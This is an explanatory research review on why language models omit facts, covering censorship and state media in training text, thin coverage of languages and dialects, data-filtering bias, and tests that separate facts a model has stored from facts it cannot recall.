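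With AI judges, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, and the larger model in each family showed the bigger difference. Answers about Russia and North Korea also tended to be more favourable in Chinese, while answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. The result also held for real users' questions, including 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

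State media may not be the only reason for this difference, since people who write in Chinese may view China more warmly than people who write in English, whatever the state publishes. The training experiment makes it less likely that those attitudes explain the whole difference, because scripted articles had a stronger effect than other Chinese text. But it can't show how much of the difference in GPT or Claude comes from official text.

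### The comparison across countries

To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. A model that answers in Icelandic, for example, has learned the language mostly from text by people in Iceland. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, institutions and leaders, in the local language and in English, and had AI judges choose the more favourable answer.

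In countries with less press freedom, the local-language answer was more often favourable than the English one. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages scored about the same, or the local-language answer was slightly less favourable. The pattern held with other measures of press freedom, and largely held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English. It did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same local languages, so these languages do not make models more positive about every government.

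The result is still a correlation, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. Countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in wealth, history and the amount of text online, and any of these could affect how models describe their governments. Press freedom scores also can't distinguish between the ways a state shapes the record. Governments that control the news often also delete criticism and frighten critics, so a favourable answer in Turkmen could result from flooding, removal, self-censorship or all three.

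Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, describes a repeat with newer models that covered 38 countries. The less press freedom a country had, the more answers in its language tended to favour its government, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Every new model was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The new models also completed the official phrases far more often than the old ones. Larger models generally memorise more text, so this increase does not show that their training text contains more propaganda.

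DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was strongly favourable to China in both languages. Its answers are weaker evidence about the effect of source text because Chinese developers also train some of their models to refuse or evade questions on sensitive subjects. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examines this in DeepSeek.

### Favourable answers and missing facts

These comparisons measure how favourable an answer is, not whether it omits facts. An answer can be more favourable because it leaves out a massacre, or because it describes the massacre in milder words and adds praise for economic growth. A judge who must choose the more favourable of two answers will pick either of these over a blunt account, though only the first omits the massacre. Waight and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence that corpora contain official wording, fairly strong evidence that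 this wording affects tone, and only suggestive evidence about missing content.

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, give an example that does involve missing content. They asked ChatGPT the same question about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-west China, in the simplified characters of the mainland and in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. In simplified characters, the answer described food, festivals and farming and ended with "some tense relations" between Uyghurs and Han people. In traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and accusations of genocide. As with the alprazolam schedule in *IatroBench*, the difference between the answers shows that the information was not missing from the corpus as a whole.

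The researchers chose that pair of answers as an illustration. Their main study compared seven Western models on more than 1,100 subjects that are sensitive in China and 491 ordinary nouns, with ten answers to each question. They trained a program to tell Baidu Baike's text from Chinese Wikipedia's, then used it to classify the models' answers. For GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two Gemini models, answers in simplified characters resembled the censored text significantly more often than answers in traditional characters. Llama also showed a significant difference on the ordinary nouns, so three of the seven models gave a clear result on this measure. For the two Claude models, the program classed many traditional answers as censored but hardly any simplified ones.

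Ahmed and colleagues also measured refusals, sentiment and word associations, and each model showed a significant difference on at least some of these. But none of these measures counts facts. Answers with many refusals or strong opinions may still contain every fact on a reference list. The program could also be responding to Baidu Baike's style.

An auditor could test directly whether censorship causes omissions by asking a model about a particular event in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. The auditor would check the answers against a list of facts from sources the government doesn't control, such as foreign court filings or satellite images, then search for each fact in the Chinese and English parts of an open corpus. If a fact is common in the English text, rare in the Chinese text, and missing only from the Chinese answers, censorship of the Chinese text is a plausible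 cause.

Training experiments could separate the effects of removal and flooding. A researcher would train one model on an uncensored collection, a second on the same collection without the documents that censors removed, and a third on the uncensored collection plus official articles. If the second model can't state a fact even with strong hints, removal has prevented it from learning the fact. If the third model leaves the fact out at first but states it when asked directly, flooding has only made the fact less prominent. Neither Waight and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues ran such a comparison.

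### What people stop reading and writing

Self-censorship is harder to measure than deletion, and some of the best-known evidence concerns reading rather than writing. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed the extent of internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney examined whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles on subjects that might attract official attention. He chose the articles using a list of terms that the US Department of Homeland Security tracks on social media, and compared the level and trend of their views before and after the revelations.

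According to *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*, monthly views of the 48 articles, on subjects such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs, rose from a low of about 2.2 million to 3.0 million just before the Snowden revelations of June 2013, then quickly fell back to 2.2 million. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, puts the drop at nearly 30%. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* gives 19.5% because it compares average views over the whole periods before and after the revelations, and the earlier period includes months with fewer views. The Standard reports that views of articles about US security forces fell much less, so a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic is unlikely to explain the result.

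Other research found weaker effects. Penney cites one study in which people changed their privacy habits after the revelations but soon returned to their old ones. He also cites an experiment that found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online changed behaviour. His own figures concern readers rather than editors, and people may continue to edit an article that readers avoid.

Losing readers can lead people to write less. Yang and Roberts cite research on China's 2005 block of Chinese Wikipedia, which reduced contributions even from editors outside the mainland. These editors could still contribute and had no new reason to be afraid, but they had lost much of their audience. Blocking a site can therefore create a gap in text from places the government doesn't control.

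Surveys of academics come closer to measuring what people leave unwritten. Greitens and Truex, in *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2019), asked researchers outside mainland China about their experiences over the previous ten years. About 9% said the authorities had "invited them to tea", a euphemism for questioning, and 26% of those who did archival research said an archive had denied them access. According to *China Scholars Need to Break Free of Beijing*, an opinion article about the survey, 70% agreed that self-censorship was a major concern in the field. That figure measures scholars' opinion of their field, not how many have dropped a subject. Inside Higher Ed reports that 562 of the 1,967 scholars contacted completed the survey, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

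*Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim et al., 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 362 China scholars in Japan. Of these, 21.8% had encountered censorship, and 43.2% considered political sensitivity when advising graduate students. The second figure matters more for a corpus, because such advice may lead a student to choose another subject and never write the original thesis. But the survey does not show how often students followed the advice, or whether it was to avoid a subject or only to take precautions.

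No published study appears to have traced self-censorship from writers to a model's answers. Ahmed and colleagues come closest, but their definition of censored text combines deletion, alteration and self-censorship, so their results can't isolate the effect of self-censorship. Yang and Roberts face the same problem with Baidu Baike, where fear may affect who becomes an editor as well as what editors write.

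Researchers might be able to isolate self-censorship by studying a sudden change in the rules, such as South Korea's 2007 rule requiring real names on certain websites. They could train identical models on equal amounts of text from before and after such a change, and compare them with models trained on text from sites that the rule did not cover. The sites' deletion records would show whether moderators had also become stricter.

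## Topics, languages and people with little text

Many subjects have little text even though nobody has tried to suppress them. A few thousand people may know a village festival well, but perhaps only three of them write about it online. In the selection formula, r is low for the festival just as it is for a censored protest, and a model may omit both from its answers.

However, the text surrounding a gap usually differs between censorship and thin coverage. If censors delete accounts of a protest, the corpus still has thousands of pages about the same city's restaurants, trains and football club. Thin coverage makes almost everything about the subject scarce, including harmless facts. An auditor who finds a gap should therefore check how often a few harmless facts about the same subject appear in the corpus before blaming suppression.

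Some knowledge exists mainly as speech. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) describes a system for Kannada, a language of southern India, that works from recordings of rural speakers. The recordings contain knowledge that no web crawl would have collected. Users search by keyword and can listen to the passage that answers their question.

### Coverage and accuracy

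Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much coverage matters. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. If the question is where Dante was born, a document counts if it names both Dante and Florence. In a sample of 300 such documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it.

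BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models of the time, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents in its training text, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The difficulty of questions about obscure things doesn't seem to explain this gap, because people given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Models also no longer did poorly on rare facts when they were given the right paragraph.

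To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model on C4, a filtered web corpus, and then trained it again without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the original model seldom answered those correctly either. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also had less training and was slightly worse overall, but this is unlikely to explain why the loss was so much greater for well-covered facts.

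Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on rare facts. That forecast now looks too pessimistic, since Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models encode most rare Wikipedia facts and mainly have trouble recalling them. Kandpal and colleagues asked plain questions, which can't show whether a model never learned a fact or just can't recall it. If a fact has its own encyclopaedia article, a low count in the training text is now better evidence of weak recall than of absence from the model, though absence is still a serious possibility for facts without an article.

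Adding another general web corpus may not help much, because facts that are rare in one corpus tend to be rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the trivia questions by how many relevant documents each of five corpora contained. The rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means identical order, even though different teams had collected the corpora in different ways. Retrieval helped more, especially with rare facts, but it only works if a relevant document exists.

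### What models leave out about Igbo culture

Igbo has about 30 million speakers, mostly in southern Nigeria, and a strong oral tradition. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues tested eight models with 296 questions on subjects such as kinship, burial and proverbs. One question is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces. The researchers worked from community sources, and changed or removed any question on which native speakers disagreed. Outsiders can easily write questions that don't fit a culture. Uzor and colleagues cite an earlier test with a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

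Models answered multiple-choice questions with four options each. Llama 3.3 70B answered 99.0% correctly in English but only 46.1% when the whole prompt was in Igbo. AfriqueQwen 14B, a model built for African languages, fell from 99.5% to 74.4%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell by only 1.1 points.

These scores suggest that most of the models had learned the facts but retrieved them less reliably in Igbo. But when the models answered 59 of the questions in their own words, the facts were missing in both languages. Native speakers scored these answers, and for most models, cultural accuracy and detail were already poor in English and did not become significantly worse in Igbo. The Igbo answers were worse mainly in the quality of the language and how well it suited the situation.

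The options may have given the answers away. Many of the wrong ones were Western customs or generalisations about Africa, which a model might rule out without knowing the right answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option in a different four-option test was right 46% of the time. The models may also have been able to recognise an Igbo custom but not recall it. Showing them the options without the questions would help separate these explanations.

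The Igbo test used mostly older models, and current ones may do better. But an auditor can't easily leave the checking to AI. AI judges agreed with the native speakers about language quality but failed to assess cultural accuracy, presumably because they had the same gaps in knowledge as the models they were grading.

### African American Language in open corpora

A variety of a language can be scarce even in a corpus where that language dominates. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to estimate which documents in 12 open corpora were AAL. It labeled 0.007% of documents as AAL in RedPajama and 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, the highest share of any corpus. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a baseline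 corpus that keeps only educational pages.

Many of these matches were wrong. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 texts that the classifier had found in versions of C4. They saw features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave at least 90%. Many false matches were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Reading the matches can't reveal AAL that the classifier missed, so the classifier's percentages are more useful for comparing corpora than for estimating the true share of AAL in any of them.

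Even the correct matches were often poor examples of AAL. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a person, and some came from company accounts imitating the style. About 12% of the documents classed as AAL in C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. The annotators also judged that roughly a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but that figure is unreliable because they agreed with one another no better than chance.

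Deas and colleagues examined corpora but did not test whether gaps in them cause models to omit anything. A corpus can contain many facts about African Americans written in other varieties of English. It is more likely to lack what speakers of African American Language tell one another in ordinary conversation, and lyrics and advertising are a poor substitute for that.

### Reports that models set aside

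Sometimes a model ignores what a person knows even when the information is in the prompt. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested this with a game in which the model must judge which of two urns some chips come from. One urn has mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model is given the colour of one chip, and another participant reports the colour of a second. These reports are true 80% of the time, but the researchers don't tell the model this. The model first rates the participant's reliability from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.5 treats the report as carrying no information, so the model in effect discards it.

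The researchers varied only the description of the participant. They used 22 descriptions and ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, with 6,600 sessions in all. The widest gap came from GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort, which discarded 46% of reports from participants described as Black and 9% from those described as white. When it did assess a participant, it trusted the Black ones slightly more, at 0.85 against 0.81. Averaged over all sessions, the figures are:

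Black participants: 0.46 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.85 = 0.69

White participants: 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.91 × 0.81 = 0.78

An auditor who excluded the 0.5s as neutral answers would conclude that the model favoured Black participants.

This gap did not appear in every model. GPT-5.6 Terra at low effort discarded 47% of the reports from white participants and 35% of those from Black participants. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded about three-quarters of the reports from each group, and Claude Opus 5 discarded none.

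Thin coverage is an unlikely explanation, because the report was in the prompt and was the same whoever gave it. Arnold and colleagues attribute the effect to training that discourages models from using race in their judgements. The models' stated reasons partly fit this account. In English, they mentioned identity in 65% of cases where they discarded a report from a "Black" participant. In Spanish, they did so in 70% of cases for *afrodescendiente* but never for *negro*. But all ten configurations were finished assistants, so the experiment can't show which stage of training was responsible.

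More text by or about Black people would probably not solve this problem, and obvious instructions made it worse. When the researchers warned Luna, running at low effort, that reports were not always accurate, the share of reports it discarded rose from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants. Giving the models evidence worked better. The gap in trust fell below 0.02 in four of five configurations when the models played twelve rounds, received a score for their estimates and learned after each round whether the report was true.

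### Gaps that developers make

Developers create further gaps when they clean the text. The makers of C4 dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, which was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only 31% of the removed documents were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics, including legislation on same-sex marriage.

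The 42% may be too high. Dodge and colleagues identified dialects with the classifier that Deas and colleagues later found to be unreliable on web pages. It misclassified lists of search terms as AAL, and if those lists often contained banned words, they would inflate the figure. But Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove AAL than mainstream White English. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural AAL conversation than lyrics and tweets. Few such transcripts are online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

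The effect on other groups depends on the type of filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web pages from 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality filter that keeps pages resembling those popular on Reddit instead removed more mentions of Western men (44.6%) than of Western women (33.1%).

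Stranisci and Hardmeier measured a much larger effect on the representation of women from quality filters than from word lists and toxicity filters, although they emphasise the harm done by the latter two. Women accounted for about 21% of all mentions before filtering and would account for about 25% after the Reddit-based filter. These are mentions of people notable enough to have an entry in Wikidata, a public database, so they are weak evidence about text on ordinary people.

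Filters can also favour certain places and occupations. *AboutMe* (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves to show that quality filters favour some topics, and therefore the people who write about them. Programs that sort pages by language also tended to miss English pages from countries where English is not the main language, especially in Asia.

Newer evidence suggests that strict filtering doesn't necessarily reduce local knowledge. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) adapted English quality filters to more than 100 languages and kept the top 10% of pages in each. On a test of cultural knowledge, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.6% with one of these filters, 61.4% with a filter built from multilingual examples, and 59.3% with a version of the filter trained only on English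 text.

The 8-billion-parameter test was unlikely to reveal a large gap, because the model had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before the researchers applied the filters to a final 63 billion. They also trained smaller models from scratch, and these scored slightly higher on regional knowledge with the adapted filter than with only basic cleaning (29.1% against 28.2%). The result is reassuring about local facts of the kind found in standard tests, but it doesn't rule out the loss of facts too obscure for anyone to have written a question about them.

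Some text never reaches the filters. Common Crawl, the archive behind many open corpora, does not collect paywalled pages or pages whose owners have opted out. Li and colleagues found that when news sites opt out, state-controlled outlets can end up with a larger share of the remaining text. An auditor can still look for a missing fact on the publisher's own site. If the site covers it at length and open corpora do not, the gap comes from collection, and a developer could fill it by licensing the text.

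Standard crawls can miss a lot of Dutch text. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training corpus contains, much of it from archives and other organisations that agreed to share their material. Part of the new text is machine translation or sentences generated from a database, so the figure overstates how much existing Dutch writing other developers had overlooked.

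Asking for permission also creates gaps. The Dutch team left out Wikipedia because its licence requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms. The digitised works from archives are at least 100 years old, so copyright no longer covers them. A model that depended on such sources could give fuller answers about the Netherlands of 1900 than about the country today.

### Telling absence from suppression

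O'Brien and colleagues deliberately created a gap by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text without documents about a hazardous area of biology. The filtered models did about as well as the others on general knowledge. On the hazardous subject, they scored no better than chance when the test hid the alternative answers. They did somewhat better when the test showed them, which is another sign that multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge.

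For comparison, the researchers took a model that had learned the subject and used post-training to suppress that knowledge. The suppressed and filtered models performed similarly before further training. The suppressed model then regained its knowledge quickly, even when the new training text came from Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects. The filtered models learned nothing about the hazardous subject from those articles, and when the new text did cover it, they learned it slowly, over thousands of training steps.

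If training on unrelated text brings a fact back, the model must have already stored it, because the new text can't have supplied it. If the fact returns only after long training on relevant text, it was probably absent from the model. This second inference is safer for a whole subject than for a single fact. O'Brien and colleagues removed most of a field, including the background needed to understand it, whereas a model that already knows a field may learn a missing fact from a few documents.

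A model with a true gap in its training text can still use information it receives later. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Some of the suppressed models still did badly, because their post-training also interfered with how they processed text on the subject. So a capable model that fails to use a clearly stated fact in its prompt has a problem other than missing training text, as with the reports in the urn game.

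### When models write the training text

Models increasingly learn from text that earlier models produced. Vanmassenhove cites research showing that a substantial part of the multilingual web is machine translation, and argues that training on such text makes rare content rarer. In other researchers' experiments, models trained repeatedly on their own output lost unlikely events first. But Vanmassenhove's paper reports no new experiment, and most of the evidence on language concerns words and grammar, such as the lost *présidentes*. Whether facts disappear in the same way depends on how developers generate the text and what they mix with it.

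Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a fact, and a model writes the next training corpus so that each new document has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of mentioning it. On average, the fact's share stays the same. But if the new corpus has only 10,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, and a model trained on that corpus alone can't learn it. With 100,000 documents, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. A model that preserves these proportions is therefore likely to lose a rare fact only when the new corpus is small relative to the fact's rarity.

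The loss is much faster if the model favours likely text. Suppose that 90% of documents give one account of an event and 10% give another, and that the model squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The rarer account falls to 1.2% after one round and 0.015% after two, however large the corpus is. A common setting for text generation squares and rescales the probability of each word in the same way.

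Keeping human text in the mixture prevents this collapse. If half of every new corpus is the original human text, the rarer account drops to 5.6% after one round and then settles at just over 5%. If developers keep all the human text and add model-written text to it, then, as with flooding, the rarer account becomes less prominent but a model may still encode it.

Developers can also use models to make rare content more common, if the facts come from another source. Van Oort and colleagues turned Wikidata entries into Dutch sentences and had a model reword them, producing text about many facts that Dutch writers may never have written down. For privacy, the researchers excluded people without a Wikipedia page. They also removed entries they considered trivial, which left out the kind of fact that people seldom write about.

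## Testing whether a missing fact is stored

O'Brien and colleagues could tell whether a subject was absent from the models or suppressed because they had the models' weights and could retrain them. Someone auditing GPT or Gemini can't do that, but the test that Calderon and colleagues published in February 2026 needs only prompts and answers.

### The procedure

The test begins with a passage that the model probably saw in training, cut off just before the fact. One passage, from the Wikipedia entry on the Scottish band Love and Money, lists the three former members of Friends Again who founded the band and stops at "along with bassist". The model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson.

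An assistant might continue the sentence without giving the name, so a second version keeps the passage but ends it with a question about the bassist. The researchers turn thinking off for both versions because the model might otherwise work out the answer from other facts.

The model next answers four questions without the passage, first with thinking off and then again with thinking on. Two are direct questions, which follow the order of the source text and ask for the bassist who helped form the band. The other two are reverse questions, which give the bassist and ask for the band. In each direction, one question stays close to the source's wording and the other uses everyday language.

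Each prompt gets eight answers, which an AI judge marks. The prompt's grade is:

grade = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model has encoded the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two completion tasks. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four questions. One success is enough for encoding because a model is unlikely to keep producing an obscure name that it hasn't stored. The standard for knowledge is stricter because knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks.

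The formula leaves out partly correct answers and responses that don't attempt the question. A model that declines seven times and answers correctly once therefore gets a perfect grade. That makes sense in a study of memory, but an audit of omissions should also count the times the model declined.

### One fact, five profiles

In the Oasis example, a tester would cut off a passage about the band's early days just before the name of the Boardwalk club. The direct questions would ask where Oasis first played, and the reverse questions would ask which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The tester would then use the results to place the fact in one of five profiles.

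| Profile | Completes the passage | Answers all four questions without thinking | Answers all four questions with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model completes the passage in seven of eight attempts. Without thinking, it answers the two direct questions correctly eight and seven times out of eight, but the two reverse questions only two and three times. The model has encoded the fact but can't reliably recall it in reverse without thinking. If thinking raises the reverse scores to six and seven, the profile is recall with thinking, and if they stay below half, it is a recall failure. An ordinary test with only the direct question would have missed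 the problem.

If the model can't complete the passage but answers correctly after thinking, it may have inferred the answer. For example, it might reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Alternatively, the completion tasks may have missed a fact the model has stored. Calderon and colleagues consider correct answers without a successful completion less reliable than recalled ones.

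### Results for 13 models

The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on WikiProfile, their set of 2,150 Wikipedia facts. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the models. It leaves out inference without encoding, which accounted for 1% or less of the facts in these six.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
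|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, among others, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but had encoded and directly recalled fewer facts. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The largest model had encoded many more facts, including many that it couldn't recall.

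The measured size of the recall problem depends partly on how strictly knowledge is defined. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. For an auditor who cares only about questions in the usual direction, the relevant figure is 83%.

Rarity reduced Gemini 3 Pro's recall of facts more than its encoding of them. The model had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages.

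Wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons between formal and everyday versions of a question. These were short questions with one right answer, so wording may still matter in open questions, where the model also has to choose what to include.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the weakness on reverse questions in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked with the name. For facts it had learned with the name first, the right name was no more likely than a random one when the question gave the description. Training on 30 rewordings of each fact didn't help, because they all kept the same order.

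The usual explanation, also given in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), is that models learn by predicting the next word. The sentence "A is B" trains the model to produce B after A. It gives the model no practice in producing A after B, which a reverse question requires.

The order in which people usually write a fact can therefore cause an omission. Articles about Tom Cruise may name his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but few texts start with her and then name her son. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to discuss private individuals, but that probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because Llama models without post-training showed the same pattern.

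Calderon and colleagues argue that models store the link in both directions but can't recall it in reverse. They base this on multiple-choice tests, in which reverse questions were no harder than direct ones and were easier for nine of the 13 models. However, a multiple-choice question puts the answer in the prompt. A model given "Oasis" as an option can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the direction it learned, without needing the reverse link.

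Some evidence suggests that models store a fact and its reverse separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained small models to fill in hidden parts of sentences. The models learned to answer many reverse questions, but accuracy was 0% when the training never hid the name that the question asked for. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse also remained far apart. The experiments used invented facts and models of up to 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to how GPT-5 stores what it learned in pretraining.

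If large models work the same way, some of the recall failures in WikiProfile come from gaps in the corpus, because people wrote those facts in only one order. The completion tasks can't detect this, since they test each fact only in the order the source uses. An auditor who finds a failure limited to reverse questions should search the corpus for sentences that state the fact in the reverse order. If there are none, adding some may be a better remedy than changing the prompt.

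### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. GPT-5's scores on direct and reverse questions differed by 9 points without thinking and by 2 points with it.

Thinking may help by making answers more varied, which gives the model more chances to reach the right one. But variety alone would not explain why the models trained to think also gave the right answer more consistently. The larger Gemma 3 models have no such training and thought only because they were prompted to. When they did, they became more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts but less likely to give it every time.

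In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two other explanations. Thinking may help just by giving the model more tokens, since it does a limited amount of computation for each one, or because the model writes down related facts that lead it to the answer. They tested both on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can answer with thinking on or off, using 1,000 varied factual questions and 1,000 simple ones from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

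To isolate the effect of extra computation, one experiment replaced the model's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on the varied questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the simple ones. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the benefit did not come only from switching to thinking mode. On the varied questions, more repetition improved accuracy up to about 2,000 tokens, then began to reduce it. No amount of repetition worked as well as real thinking.

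One question was about the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, after thinking, although its thinking had only restated the question and planned a web search. It also answered 2018 when given the repeated phrase, but not when given the single phrase.

To isolate the related facts, the researchers used a second model to list the facts in Gemini's thinking. They removed anything already in the question and any statement that linked the answer to the question. They turned thinking off and gave Gemini the list. The list produced most of the benefit of thinking, and much more than meaningless text of the same length did.

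Gemini gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without thinking. When it thought, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. After the researchers removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth, Gemini could still name him from the other nine kings.

The filter left in some mentions of the answer that did not resolve the question, and these could have given the answer away. But when a stricter filter removed every mention, the list still clearly beat the meaningless text. Related facts therefore seem to help the model recall the answer.

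An auditor can use this by asking a model to write what it can about a subject before asking for the missing fact. In *MAPLE*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompting methods on 1,303 facts. They had checked that a sentence stating each fact appears word for word in the training corpus of OLMo 2, one of the models they tested. The methods recovered more missed answers than techniques that adjust a model's internal states or its choice of words. But they also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, so an auditor should also ask the plain question.

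### When thinking misleads

The facts a model writes while thinking may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 samples of thinking for each question. On the varied questions, 41.4% of the samples with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the simple questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

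Hard questions cause both false facts and wrong answers, which explains part of the difference. When the researchers compared samples for the same question, those with false facts still tended to do worse. This is consistent with false facts misleading the model, but poor recall for some other reason could also produce both kinds of error in a sample. The researchers did not insert false facts to test their effect.

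Choosing only samples with verified facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the varied questions and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the simple ones. An auditor who can read a model's thinking should check the facts in it before treating the answer as evidence of what the model has stored.

Thinking also takes time and money, and leading models could recall 10–20% of the WikiProfile facts only by thinking. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning may make some of these facts easier to recall directly.

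### Later models

No published profile appears to cover models newer than GPT-5.2, but other tests suggest that recall is still a problem. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock market prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. When the question proposed a score, the model accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time.

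They found a possible reason by fine-tuning smaller open models on invented facts. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it, and after further training on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce it before they lost the ability to recognise it. A yes-or-no question may therefore reveal a fact that an open question misses. The auditor also has to ask about a plausible false version, because a model that answers yes to every question would appear to have stored every fact.

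In this study, raising the effort setting so that the models thought more made no meaningful difference to how often they produced the right answer. They may already have gained most of the benefit at the low setting, and a basketball score has few related facts that could lead a model to it. The result is a reason not to expect thinking to help models recall every kind of fact.

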